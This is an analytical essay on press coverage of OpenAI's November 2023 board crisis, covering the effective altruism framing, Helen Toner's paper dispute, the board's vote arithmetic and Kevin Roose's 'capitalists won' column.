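# The New York Times on effective altruism and OpenAI's board crisis, November 2023

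## Altman's firing and the first reports of the board's ties to effective altruism

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had the job back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out had left the board. The day after the firing, The New York Times reported that two of the directors had ties to effective altruism, and it presented the firing largely as a conflict between fast growth and AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems, including any more capable than people, from causing serious harm.

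Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. It started in Britain, and much of its money has gone to causes such as global health. Part of the movement prioritizes reducing catastrophic risk from AI. During the crisis, the technology journalist Casey Newton noted in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* that EA groups were funding research on that risk well before ChatGPT. By November 2023 the name had become a liability. Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's most famous adherents, had built the cryptocurrency exchange FTX with the stated aim of giving his fortune away, and a jury had just convicted him of fraud.

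OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit company to raise billions of dollars from investors, and OpenAI (2019) announced that the nonprofit's board would control the new company. Investors and staff signed agreements that put OpenAI's mission before their returns. The mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly software that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The board could therefore dismiss the chief executive without asking Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

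Six people sat on the board in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur with a post at the RAND Corporation; and Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

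- Friday 17 November: Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Brockman resigned that night, and senior researchers followed him.
- Saturday 18 November: Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote to staff about the reasons for the firing. Investors pressed the board to take Altman back.
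- Sunday 19 November: The board stood by its decision and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman.
- Monday 20 November: Nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed too, and said he regretted his part in the firing.
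- Night of 21 to 22 November: OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return. D'Angelo stayed on the board; Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him.

The board's public reason for firing Altman was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no example, and other people offered three explanations. The ideological explanation was that directors wanted AI developed more slowly or cautiously than Altman did. The trust explanation was that they no longer believed what he told them, including about safety procedures. The control explanation was that the firing was a struggle over who would hold power on the board and in the company.

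Ideology and a loss of trust in Altman can overlap as explanations for the firing. A director who finds that the chief executive has misdescribed a safety review, for example, loses trust in him and also worries about safety. But a shared belief in effective altruism may have influenced the directors' votes if they acted on ideology, while it explains little if they acted because Altman misled them, since any director can object to being misled.

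### Metz's article, claim by claim

Cade Metz, a technology reporter at the Times, published *The Fear and Tension That Led to Sam Altman's Ouster at OpenAI* on Saturday 18 November, the day after Altman's firing. He could not reach Altman or any of the four directors who had voted to remove him. The evidence for his main claims varies widely.

| Claim | Source given |
|---|---|
| Sutskever increasingly worried that OpenAI's technology could be dangerous and that Altman paid the risk too little attention | Three people familiar with Sutskever's thinking |
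| Sutskever objected to what he saw as his diminished role | Two of those three people |
| Jakub Pachocki, formerly below Sutskever, had risen to a position alongside him | Two people familiar with the matter |
| The firing had nothing to do with malfeasance or with safety practices, among other things | A message to staff that the Times had seen |
| McCauley and Toner have ties to the Rationalist and EA movements | None |
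| Sutskever was "increasingly aligned with those beliefs" | None |
| The firing brought a conflict between fast growth and AI safety into focus | None |
| The vote showed the reach of "a philosophical movement devoted to the fear of AI" | None |

All the sourced claims about motive concern Sutskever. Metz had decent evidence that Sutskever was worried about safety. He also had evidence, from two of the same people, that Sutskever resented losing rank, and Pachocki's promotion supported that account. In the next paragraph, Metz referred to all of this as "that conflict between fast growth and AI safety", although a grievance about rank fits the control explanation rather than the ideological one.

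The article has no sourced claim about the motives of D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, and nobody in it, named or anonymous, says that ties to EA decided a vote. Metz writes that the vote "showed" the movement's place in tech culture, and several paragraphs later he states the ties in one sentence and describes the community's fears in the next few. The inference that connects these statements is his own. It might be right, but the vote could show the movement's influence only if the movement had influenced it, which nobody had established.

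The missing source for the ties matters less, because they were on the public record and reporters do not normally cite a source for somebody's CV. The phrase "devoted to the fear of AI" is harder to defend. It describes some people in EA and much of the Rationalist movement, a mostly online community that is interested in reasoning better and has long worried about AI, but not EA as a whole, which also pays for malaria nets. Metz treated the two movements as a single community, so his readers had no way to tell them apart.

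The arithmetic of the vote also counts against a simple EA story. With six directors, a majority took four votes. McCauley and Toner had two. They needed both Sutskever and D'Angelo, and the evidence of EA ties for those two is thin or absent. (The same arithmetic means that the firing would have failed without McCauley or without Toner, so their reasons matter. It just cannot have been a purely EA operation.)

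Timing is a second difficulty with attributing the firing to EA, because people with strong EA connections had sat on the board for years, through the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, without removing anybody. The list of directors OpenAI published in March 2019 already included McCauley and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, the large EA-aligned foundation that had given OpenAI $30 million. The board had since shrunk, with Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, leaving in March 2023, so two directors now had more influence than before. That explains why they could act in November, but not why they wanted to.

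Metz also made a small factual error, writing that Altman turned OpenAI into a for-profit company in 2018. The for-profit arm dates from 2019, and the nonprofit kept control of it. A reader who believes OpenAI had simply become a business will find it strange that directors would put anything ahead of growth, and may look to EA for an explanation. But the company's own documents obliged the directors to put the mission first, whatever they thought of EA.

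### How strong the ties were

Toner and McCauley had stronger ties to effective altruism than Metz's one sentence conveyed. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy before she moved to Georgetown. In 2020 she published a post on an EA website about staying motivated in the face of the world's problems, which Gizmodo's *Magic Intelligence in the Sky* drew attention to shortly before the firing. McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures UK, the charity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations. Both women also advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that came out of EA circles. Newton wrote simply that both had worked in the movement.

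Sutskever co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and he plainly thought such systems could be dangerous. But no report from that week named a post he had held in an EA organisation or cited a statement in which he called himself an effective altruist. Fortune (2023), which repeated the point about Toner and McCauley on 20 November, said it was not clear whether Sutskever belonged to the EA camp. Metz's phrase "increasingly aligned with those beliefs" is true of him if it refers to the belief that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but many researchers with no interest in EA believe that too.

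The evidence tying D'Angelo to effective altruism is weaker still. He had a business connection to Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy. The two had worked together at Facebook, and D'Angelo sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, Asana. In May 2023, D'Angelo also signed a one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it too, so the signature doesn't help explain why D'Angelo voted to fire him.

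### Two denials in one weekend

In a message to staff, Lightcap ruled out "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety or security/privacy practices". Metz quoted this without naming him. Newton named him and also printed the next sentence, where Lightcap attributed the firing to "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". Read together, the two sentences contradict the ideological explanation and give a mild form of the trust explanation. Metz quoted only from the first, then went on with the story of safety against growth without explaining how both that story and Lightcap's denial could be right.

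Lightcap's memo is good evidence of what OpenAI's management had learned by Saturday morning, but weaker evidence of what the four directors were thinking on Friday. He was not a director and had not been present for the board's deliberations. He also had an obvious interest in calming staff and customers, and two days later he signed the letter demanding that the directors resign.

Shear was better placed to know. The directors had picked him, and he wrote that he had checked their reasoning before he took the job. He posted on X that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was completely different. He added that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models. Shear had himself argued publicly for slowing AI development, so he had no personal distaste for the ideological explanation. But he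 was trying to keep a staff in revolt from leaving, and he promised an independent investigation in the same statement, which suggests that he did not yet have the full story.

Shear's use of the word "specific" excludes a dispute over, for example, whether to release a particular model, but it doesn't exclude every concern about safety. The directors could have stopped believing what Altman told them, including what he said about safety work. They could also have been uneasy about the pace in general, although Shear's remark about commercial products makes that reading harder to support.

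Some evidence that weekend supported the other side. Newton reported that Sutskever defended the firing at a staff meeting afterward as necessary "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity", and that some employees took him to mean Altman was moving too fast. They may have been right, but the phrase is OpenAI's mission statement almost word for word, and a director with any of the three motives could have used it.

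The Times did report Shear's denial, and successive versions of its running explainer, *What Just Happened in the World of Artificial Intelligence?* (2023), show how the paper handled it afterwards. The explainer changed 17 times. The earliest versions, from Monday 20 November, said the turmoil had exposed a "split" over whether AI was the most important technology since web browsers or was potentially dangerous. Editors soon softened this to a "debate" about a technology that could be both. By then the paper was also quoting Shear's statement, with "particular" in place of "specific", and a memo in which the board blamed Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency". The account of Sutskever's alarm about safety and his complaint about his role appeared higher up, and a paragraph on an industry divided between "so-called doomers" and optimists appeared further down. The text did not explain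 how to reconcile the denial with the rest.

Later on Monday, the Times cut Sutskever's complaint about his diminished role from the explainer, leaving only his worry about safety, but kept Shear's denial. After Altman's return, the Times rewrote the piece from the top. A version from after the rewrite omits Shear's denial and the memo about transparency. It keeps Sutskever's alarm and the mention of "doomers", and adds a line each on McCauley's and Toner's links to the Rationalist and EA movements.

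Some of these cuts have an innocent explanation. Shear had lost his job after about two days, so an editor shortening a long explainer would naturally cut him. The board's phrase about candour also survived every revision. Even so, the cuts removed the best evidence against the ideological explanation and kept the evidence for it. The lines about effective altruism varied more. *What Happened in the World of Artificial Intelligence?* (Koblin, Granville and Karaian, 2023), also written after the reinstatement, describes Toner and McCauley only by their jobs and omits Shear's denial.

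### Semafor's version and Lovely's reply

The news site Semafor went much further than Metz, arguing that EA's inexperience and insularity had helped to produce a bungled firing. It said that D'Angelo, as well as Toner and McCauley, had "deep ties" to the movement, and it described Sutskever's views on AI as generally sympathetic to EA. If true, this would have linked EA to all four directors who voted to fire Altman, a majority of the six-member board, rather than to only two.

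The journalist Garrison Lovely disputed the claim a day later in *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, published in Obsolete. He found that Semafor's only evidence about D'Angelo was the connection with Moskovitz and an assertion, with no link to a source, that D'Angelo had echoed EA's concerns about AI. None of the long-time effective altruists Lovely asked considered D'Angelo one of them. Toner's name appeared 87 times on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and McCauley's appeared 24 times, but D'Angelo's never did. As for Sutskever, Lovely asked whether Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking, who both worried about superintelligent machines, were also "generally sympathetic to EA."

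Counting mentions of a name on a forum is a rough test, because it measures how much a community talks about somebody and would miss a quiet sympathiser. But Semafor needed to support its claim, and a seat on Asana's board does not do that. Lovely also objected to the charge of inexperience, since half of the directors who fired Altman held senior posts at multibillion-dollar companies they had co-founded. He agreed that the firing was botched, but doubted that two effective altruists had made two seasoned executives incompetent. He also pointed out that the article omitted Bankman-Fried's past role as Semafor's biggest outside investor.

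Before the firing, OpenAI had told the technology site VentureBeat, "None of our board members are effective altruists." Gizmodo contrasted this statement with Toner's post and McCauley's seat at Effective Ventures, and Lovely later called it "bullshit". The statement is perhaps defensible if "effective altruist" is a label that people must choose for themselves, since plenty of people with jobs in the movement decline it. But it was misleading as an answer to a reporter asking about the board's connections. Metz correctly counted two effective altruists on the board, while OpenAI had counted none and Semafor had come close to counting four.

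The ideological explanation still spread quickly. On 18 November, Lichtenberg and Ivanova's *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman's firing the biggest tech scandal* (2023) treated it as the leading early theory, though the cause was unclear. Vinod Khosla was less cautious in *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, where he blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. His firm had invested in OpenAI, and he gave no account of the board's deliberations, so his essay is evidence of little beyond how investors felt.

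About a week after Altman's return, Semafor published a report that conflicted with its earlier story. A person familiar with the negotiations said the board had not fired Altman over the risks of OpenAI's technology and had not been worried about the pace of its progress. A senior employee said staff had repeatedly heard the same thing but had never heard what the dispute was about. Both sources were anonymous, and at least one was passing on what others had said, but their accounts agreed with those of Lightcap and Shear and with the board's two statements.

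In *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry*, published on 30 November 2023, Mathew Ingram of the Columbia Journalism Review went through several rival theories, described Toner and Sutskever as two of the strongest advocates of a slow and cautious approach, and concluded that the accelerators had won. His account of Toner's role relied on press reports, including the Times's, that she had quarrelled with Altman over a paper she had written.

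## The dispute over Helen Toner's paper

Toner wrote the paper, *Decoding Intentions: Artificial Intelligence and Costly Signals*, with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published it in October 2023, a few weeks before she voted to fire Altman. The paper is mostly about how governments can tell whether other governments and companies mean what they say about AI. OpenAI is an example in the last of its three case studies.

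CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action that its sender can't back down from without political, reputational or financial harm. Outsiders learn very little from a promise that can be broken without consequences, because a company that cares about safety and one that only wants to look careful can put out the same press release. If breaking the promise would do serious harm to the company, a careless one has a reason not to make it.

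Imbrie, Daniels and Toner described four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the sender pays.

| Kind | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only on breaking a public commitment | A public promise to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | In the future, as the commitment continues | Sustained verification of AI systems |
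| Reducible costs | At the start, though later actions can offset the cost | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily |

Toner and her co-authors applied these ideas to military AI, to the US government's promotion of AI that respects human rights and privacy, and to companies' releases of large language models. In the case study on companies, they compared two attempts to go beyond public statements. OpenAI had published a "system card" with GPT-4 that described the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, had delayed releasing its chatbot, Claude.

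The three authors wrote that researchers had received the system card well, but that it had done less to convince a wider audience of OpenAI's commitment to safety. They blamed the release of ChatGPT four months earlier. They acknowledged that OpenAI had meant ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, and that its underlying model was already in wide use, which was presumably why the company had not published such detailed safety tests for it. But ChatGPT's success alarmed competitors, and Google created a "green lane" to get products through internal review faster. The authors thought this looked like the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. They also listed other people's complaints about OpenAI, which concerned copyright, the working conditions of data annotators, and how easily users could get around its models' safeguards.

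Anthropic had waited to release Claude until another company had a similarly capable product on the market. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner counted the revenue it gave up as an installment cost. They wrote that the delay showed a willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur", the phrase newspapers quoted most from the paper. In context, the companies cutting corners were the ones rushing to catch up, and OpenAI's fault was to have set off the rush. The phrase is easy to misread as an accusation that OpenAI itself cut corners, but even read correctly, it was a pointed criticism for an OpenAI director to publish.

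The praise for Anthropic is also open to question. A delay is a costly signal only if the company could have sold the product earlier and chose not to, and outsiders cannot easily check why it waited.

All this takes up a small part of the paper. Neither CSET's one-page *Summary of Decoding Intentions* nor the executive summary mentions OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Altman's complaint

Metz, Mickle and Isaac made the dispute public in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, which the Times published on 21 November 2023 and updated after Altman's return. They had much better evidence than Metz had offered three days earlier, including an email in which Altman complained to colleagues that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's approach. He said he had reprimanded Toner, and that the paper was dangerous to the company while the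 Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition regulator, was investigating the data OpenAI had used to build its technology. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote.

Toner defended the paper as academic work on how hard it is for the public to understand the intentions of those who develop AI. According to the Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a reprint of a longer Times account from 9 December, she also offered to write the board an apology, and Altman accepted. He then emailed the executives about the reprimand. The Wall Street Journal reported that Toner told the board she wished she had phrased things better and had not expected readers beyond academia.

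Altman's argument from the FTC inquiry is fairly weak. The paper's passages about OpenAI mostly concern the timing of releases and their effect on competitors, and rely on public events, so an investigator would have learned little from them about training data. His general point is better, because readers give extra weight to a director's criticism of her own company, and a director who thinks a release was a mistake can say so in the boardroom. The paper's praise for Anthropic was also bound to cause offense. Three people told the Times that Anthropic's founders had tried to get the board to remove Altman before leaving OpenAI in 2021, though Anthropic denied it.

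Sutskever, like Altman, disliked the paper. He testified about it in October 2025, in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had brought against Altman and the company. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he called the paper a strange thing for Toner to have done and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He recalled that she had praised Anthropic but not what her criticism of OpenAI was. Sutskever had voted with Toner to fire Altman, so he had no obvious reason to take Altman's side about the paper.

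OpenAI's directors had to put its mission first. A director of an ordinary company who praises a competitor's restraint is probably failing at her job, but an OpenAI director could properly ask whether the company's releases were making the AI race worse, even if a think-tank paper was a poor place to raise the question.

The Times also reported, citing one person involved in the talks, that senior OpenAI leaders, including Sutskever, later discussed whether Toner should leave the board. Sutskever has since confirmed under oath that he discussed her removal with Altman and "at least at one point" expressed support for it.

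### Six directors and three empty seats

Three directors had left the board during 2023, reducing it from nine members to six: Reid Hoffman; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. Two people familiar with the board's deliberations told the Times that the remaining directors vetted four candidates for one of the vacant seats but could not agree on any.

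If Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had voted together against D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, neither side would have had the four votes needed to appoint anybody. Toner's departure would have left five directors and lowered the majority to three, as the table shows.

| Situation | With Altman | Against him | Majority | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Six directors, Sutskever with Altman | 3 | 3 | 4 | Deadlock |
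| Toner gone, Sutskever with Altman | 3 | 2 | 3 | Altman's side can appoint directors |
| Toner gone, Sutskever against Altman | 2 | 3 | 3 | The others can fire Altman |
| Toner gone, two Altman allies appointed, Sutskever against Altman | 4 | 3 | 4 | Altman's side keeps control |
| Six directors, Sutskever against Altman | 2 | 4 | 4 | The others can fire Altman, as they did |

Removing Toner would still have left Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley with three of the five votes, enough to oust Altman. If two directors friendly to Altman had then joined, he could have kept control of the board even without Sutskever's support.

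Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, made the argument from these numbers as soon as the Times report came out. Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about AI, reposted the core of it on 22 November. Gwern called the disputed passage "an inoffensive page in a paper no one read" and considered it a pretext. He argued that removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint one sympathetic director and then more, until nobody could check him. Gwern added that Altman, as an experienced investor and executive, must have counted the votes, and that the other directors had too, which was why nobody could agree on new members.

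Gwern's argument explains why a few paragraphs in a think-tank paper led to talk of removing a director, and it fits the long deadlock. But Gwern infers Altman's motive from what he stood to gain. Altman could have benefited from Toner's departure and also been sincerely angry about the paper. Sutskever, whose interests were very different, testified that he too found it objectionable.

Altman may not have had the bloc of three votes shown in the table's first two rows. The Times called Sutskever's decision to side against him unexpected, and Gwern at first described Sutskever as an Altman loyalist who had switched at the last moment. But Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" to Altman. The pretext theory could still be true, because it requires only that Altman believed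 he had the votes. But Sutskever's support for removing Toner is hard to interpret, because he would have lost an ally if she had left. He may have been sincere, or he may have been avoiding an argument with Altman, whom he hoped to see fired.

### What Altman told the other directors

Even with Sutskever's support, Altman had no obvious way to force Toner out. If all six directors had voted on her removal, they would probably have tied again. He needed her to resign or stand aside, or a fourth vote from D'Angelo or McCauley.

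In the most serious allegation about the affair, people with knowledge of the conversations told the Times that Altman called other directors and said McCauley wanted Toner off the board. When directors later asked McCauley about this, she said it was "absolutely false", according to the Star-Advertiser reprint. An OpenAI spokesperson said the story "significantly differs from Sam's recollection of these conversations" and that the company looked forward to an independent review. If Altman did say it, he was claiming one of the two votes that could have broken the tie. A director who believed him might have concluded that Toner would be removed anyway.

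Other accounts agree on the main point. Two people familiar with the discussions told Time magazine in December 2023 that Altman had falsely told one director that another wanted Toner removed immediately. In testimony played at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, Toner said that Sutskever was the director Altman had told. Field and Lopatto (2026), covering the trial for The Verge, reported that Toner said the director Altman had cited denied ever suggesting that she be removed.

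These accounts are less independent than they look, because most of them probably trace back to the four directors who fired Altman. The spokesperson, though, disputed the story without giving another version of what Altman said. A person familiar with Altman's perspective told The New Yorker that he admitted being "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director but denied trying to manipulate the board. So both sides agree that he tried to remove Toner, but they disagree about whether he misled her colleagues to do it. An honest misunderstanding of something McCauley said is still possible.

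### Effective altruism as a reason to remove Toner

The Times report on the feuding board does not mention effective altruism, but The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders and employees were increasingly worried that the press would portray them as "a bunch of effective altruists". Bankman-Fried had been convicted a few weeks earlier, and some of the worry centred on Toner because she had worked at Open Philanthropy. Two days before Altman's firing, executives discussed the problem on a Slack channel that included Sutskever. One wrote that the company needed to "uplevel" its "independence", which the Journal explained meant putting more distance between OpenAI and the movement.

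In this account, effective altruism was a reason for executives to want a director gone, whereas in Metz's first article it was a reason for directors to want the chief executive gone. A reader who knew only that "EA was involved" in the crisis could easily misunderstand who wanted whom gone. The evidence for the executives' worry is much better, since the Journal quoted what they had written. Their worry is also consistent with the denial OpenAI had given VentureBeat.

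Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who shares the concern about AI risk, went further in *OpenAI #12*. He concluded that the story about safety and effective altruism was false except as Altman's motive for trying to remove directors. His rejection of the story is close to what Lightcap and Shear had said during the crisis, but his claim about Altman's motive goes beyond the published evidence. The Journal's account does not place Altman in the Slack discussion, and the complaints in his email were about criticism of OpenAI, praise for a competitor and a federal inquiry. Executives can also worry that a label looks bad in the press without objecting to a director's beliefs.

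Gwern thought that the Slack messages had changed Sutskever's mind by showing him that Altman's stated reason for removing Toner was not the real one. That would have explained why the board acted so suddenly. But the Journal later reported that in early October Sutskever had recommended to fellow directors that they fire Altman, and had given about 20 examples of what he considered deception. Gwern then conceded that the messages might not have mattered so much.

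### Which explanation the episode supports

Toner's own account emphasizes trust. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, covered the podcast interview in which she first explained the decision at length. She said that after the paper came out, Altman started lying to other directors to push her off the board. This was in late October, she said, when board members were already seriously discussing whether to fire him. At the trial, Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported, she attributed the firing to a "pattern of behavior" that included problems with honesty, rather than to any single action. Time's sources had similarly said that the episode was typical of how Altman undermined the board's oversight, but that it did not prompt the decision.

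Toner has an interest in saying that the board fired Altman for dishonesty, because that reflects better on her than firing him for trying to remove her. But the timing supports her, because Sutskever had started lobbying for Altman's dismissal before Altman tried to remove her from the board. The dispute over the paper therefore cannot have started the board's discussions, although it may have made the directors more determined and quicker to act.

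The episode also gives good support to the control explanation. The vacant seats and the attempt to remove Toner show a real contest over who would hold power on the board, regardless of what anyone said about McCauley. Control and trust are hard to separate here because the statement Altman allegedly invented concerned the membership of the board that was supposed to supervise him. Directors who believed he had invented it had reason both to distrust him and to fear losing their majority.

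The dispute also gives some support, though less, to the ideological explanation. A month before the vote, Toner had endorsed in her paper the view that ChatGPT's release had pushed competitors to move dangerously fast, so she was clearly concerned about the industry's pace. When OpenAI's executives told the directors, hours after the firing, that they were endangering the company, she replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". Critics took the remark as proof of fanaticism. Toner later told the Journal that the company had been trying to intimidate her into bringing Altman back, an accusation also reported by Fortune (2023). Her answer was defensible as a reading of OpenAI's founding documents. Sutskever, who also heard it, testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely"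 no.

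## Kevin Roose's column "A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now"

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the Times, gave his verdict on the crisis as soon as OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back. In *A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now*, which Portside reprinted, he allowed that people could describe the past five days in many ways, including as a boardroom drama or a tug of war over a start-up. But he thought they were "most importantly, a fight between two dueling visions of artificial intelligence". His argument went roughly like this:

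1. In one vision, AI is a tool like the steam engine or the personal computer, and it can bring prosperity and make a lot of money for the businesses that use it well.
2. In the other, AI is a "leviathan", something like an alien life form, and people must restrain it before it takes over and kills them.
3. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley were typical of the people who thought hardest about AI a decade ago, who regarded it with fear and awe. That mood explains why OpenAI gave a nonprofit board control of the company.
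4. Those three had now left the board. Taylor and Summers, both establishment business figures, had joined it, and Microsoft would probably get a larger say.
5. So "Team Capitalism won. Team Leviathan lost."

Roose noted that Anthropic had become a public benefit corporation, a legal form meant to shield it from market pressure, and that an open-source movement wanted to keep AI free of corporate control. He called these "the last vestiges of the old era of A.I." and ended his forecast with "Full speed ahead."

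The column makes claims about motive (the fight was over visions of AI) and power (investors now prevail over the nonprofit), and a forecast (restraint through corporate governance is a thing of the past). Each could be right without the others. For example, a board that has to take back the chief executive it fired loses as much power whether it fired him for dishonesty or for moving too fast.

### Whether the fight was over visions of AI

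Roose offered very little evidence about motive. He assigned three directors to a type and described what people of that type tended to believe. He quoted no director, and he left out the board's stated reason (Altman's lack of candour) and Shear's denial, which the Times had reported two days earlier. A columnist has more room to interpret than a reporter, but why four people voted as they did is a question of fact. The summary above the column was more careful, describing the fight as "at least partly" about dueling visions.

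Roose's account of effective altruism was fairer than Metz's. He described it as a movement that uses data and rationality to make moral decisions, and did not mention devotion to fear. But he wrote that "many" people like the directors belonged to such groups without saying which of the three did, so a reader could easily conclude that Sutskever was an effective altruist.

D'Angelo is a serious problem for the two-team story. He voted to fire Altman, which should put him on Team Leviathan, but he kept his seat on the board that supposedly marked Team Capitalism's victory. Roose called him the only holdover from the old board and did not mention how he had voted. Altman is hard to place too. Guest and Meaker (2023), in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, recalled that he had toured the world that year warning governments about the existential dangers of the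 technology he was building. Like many people in the industry, he thought AI was both a hugely valuable product and a possible catastrophe.

Other writers read the same events differently on 22 November, the day the column appeared. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) called the crisis "a Fight For Control" that Altman had started, although he said the two sides were fighting partly over the company's direction. Ezra Klein, a Times opinion columnist, published *The Unsettling Lesson of the OpenAI Mess*, which Tony (2023) reposted in *Ezra Klein on AI*. Klein wrote that the best explanation he had found in his reporting was the board's own, that Altman had made it hard for the directors to do their job of controlling the for-profit company. Part of the difficulty was slow, opaque or misleading communication. Another part was "the pace of commercialization", along with the contracts OpenAI was signing and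 the products it was pushing into development, so Klein still gave some weight to the ideological explanation.

On 1 December, Ezra Klein told Roose and Newton, his guests on The Ezra Klein Show's *A Lot Has Happened in A.I. Let’s Catch Up* (2023), that AI safety was "clearly" not the cause of the board's falling-out with Altman. He said he had heard this from both sides but had resisted it for some time because a disagreement about safety seemed so fundamental. He introduced the point with "I first agree", which suggests that one of his guests had just made it. New Savanna's *The OpenAI Affair and the Nature of Business* (2023) transcribes part of the conversation.

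It is not entirely clear what Roose agreed to. After his remark about safety, Klein argued that the board had tried to use its power and found that it couldn't, and that the new directors did not share Toner's and McCauley's views on safety and would care whether OpenAI made money. He then asked whether he was getting the story wrong. "No, I think that's right," Roose replied. His answer most directly concerns the new board. Roose did not respond to the remark about safety by defending his claim about motive, but he did not explicitly withdraw that claim either.

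Roose stood by his claim about power. He told Klein that OpenAI's structure was "bowing to the requirements of shareholder capitalism", because companies that need so much money must make concessions to the people who supply it. He expected OpenAI to run much more like a traditional technology company. He also said that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had been both amazed and terrified by AI. That description is better than the one in his column, and it largely undermines the division into two opposing teams.

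Klein's change of mind is decent evidence against the claim about motive. He had spoken to people on both sides and was contradicting part of what he had published nine days earlier. But his sources were unnamed, and both sides had reasons to play down safety. The former directors did not want to look like fanatics, and Altman's supporters did not want him to look reckless.

Rob Wiblin reached a similar view that December on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism. He said nearly everyone involved in the dispute insisted that it was not about a specific disagreement on safety or strategy. He thought people had jumped to that conclusion because AI risk was already in the news and those involved were sharing so little reliable information. Wiblin disclosed that McCauley sat on the board of his organisation's fiscal sponsor, but said this had given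 him no inside knowledge. He thought a milder version of Roose's idea was possible, in which the directors doubted that OpenAI's leaders were treating the work with the seriousness and integrity it needed. That is close to the trust explanation, but it would also account for why people worried about AI would care so much about candour.

### Whether the investors had won

Before the crisis, investors had very little formal power over OpenAI. Fortune (2023) reported that they had no seats on the board, and that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, learned of the firing a minute before the public did. Nadella then said he would push for changes to the board's structure. If the investors had no formal way to reverse the firing and it was reversed anyway, Roose had good reason to think that the formal structure was not what mattered.

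Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, objected that Altman's return had kept OpenAI's staff at a company controlled by a nonprofit, when they might have gone to Microsoft. This is a good point. Microsoft belongs to its shareholders and has no charter that puts humanity ahead of them, so the capitalists' victory would have been much more complete if nearly all of OpenAI's researchers had moved there. Graham was not a neutral observer, though his objection does not depend on who made it. Altman had succeeded him as head of Y Combinator and had an indirect interest in OpenAI through the firm, which he confirmed in court, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

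Its weakness is that the staff got Altman back by threatening to leave for Microsoft. Willison (2023), in *I'm on the Newsroom Robots podcast, with thoughts on the OpenAI board*, noted that about 700 employees had signed the letter, which he felt "dents this idea of them as plucky independents" keeping AI out of corporate hands. Klein similarly argued in his column that Nadella could not stop the board from firing Altman but could make the firing pointless by offering everybody a job. Klein wrote that the board had been designed as an off button, but "there is no off button", because the for-profit had shown that it could reassemble elsewhere. Even a successful shutdown would have left Google, Meta, Anthropic and others building similar systems.

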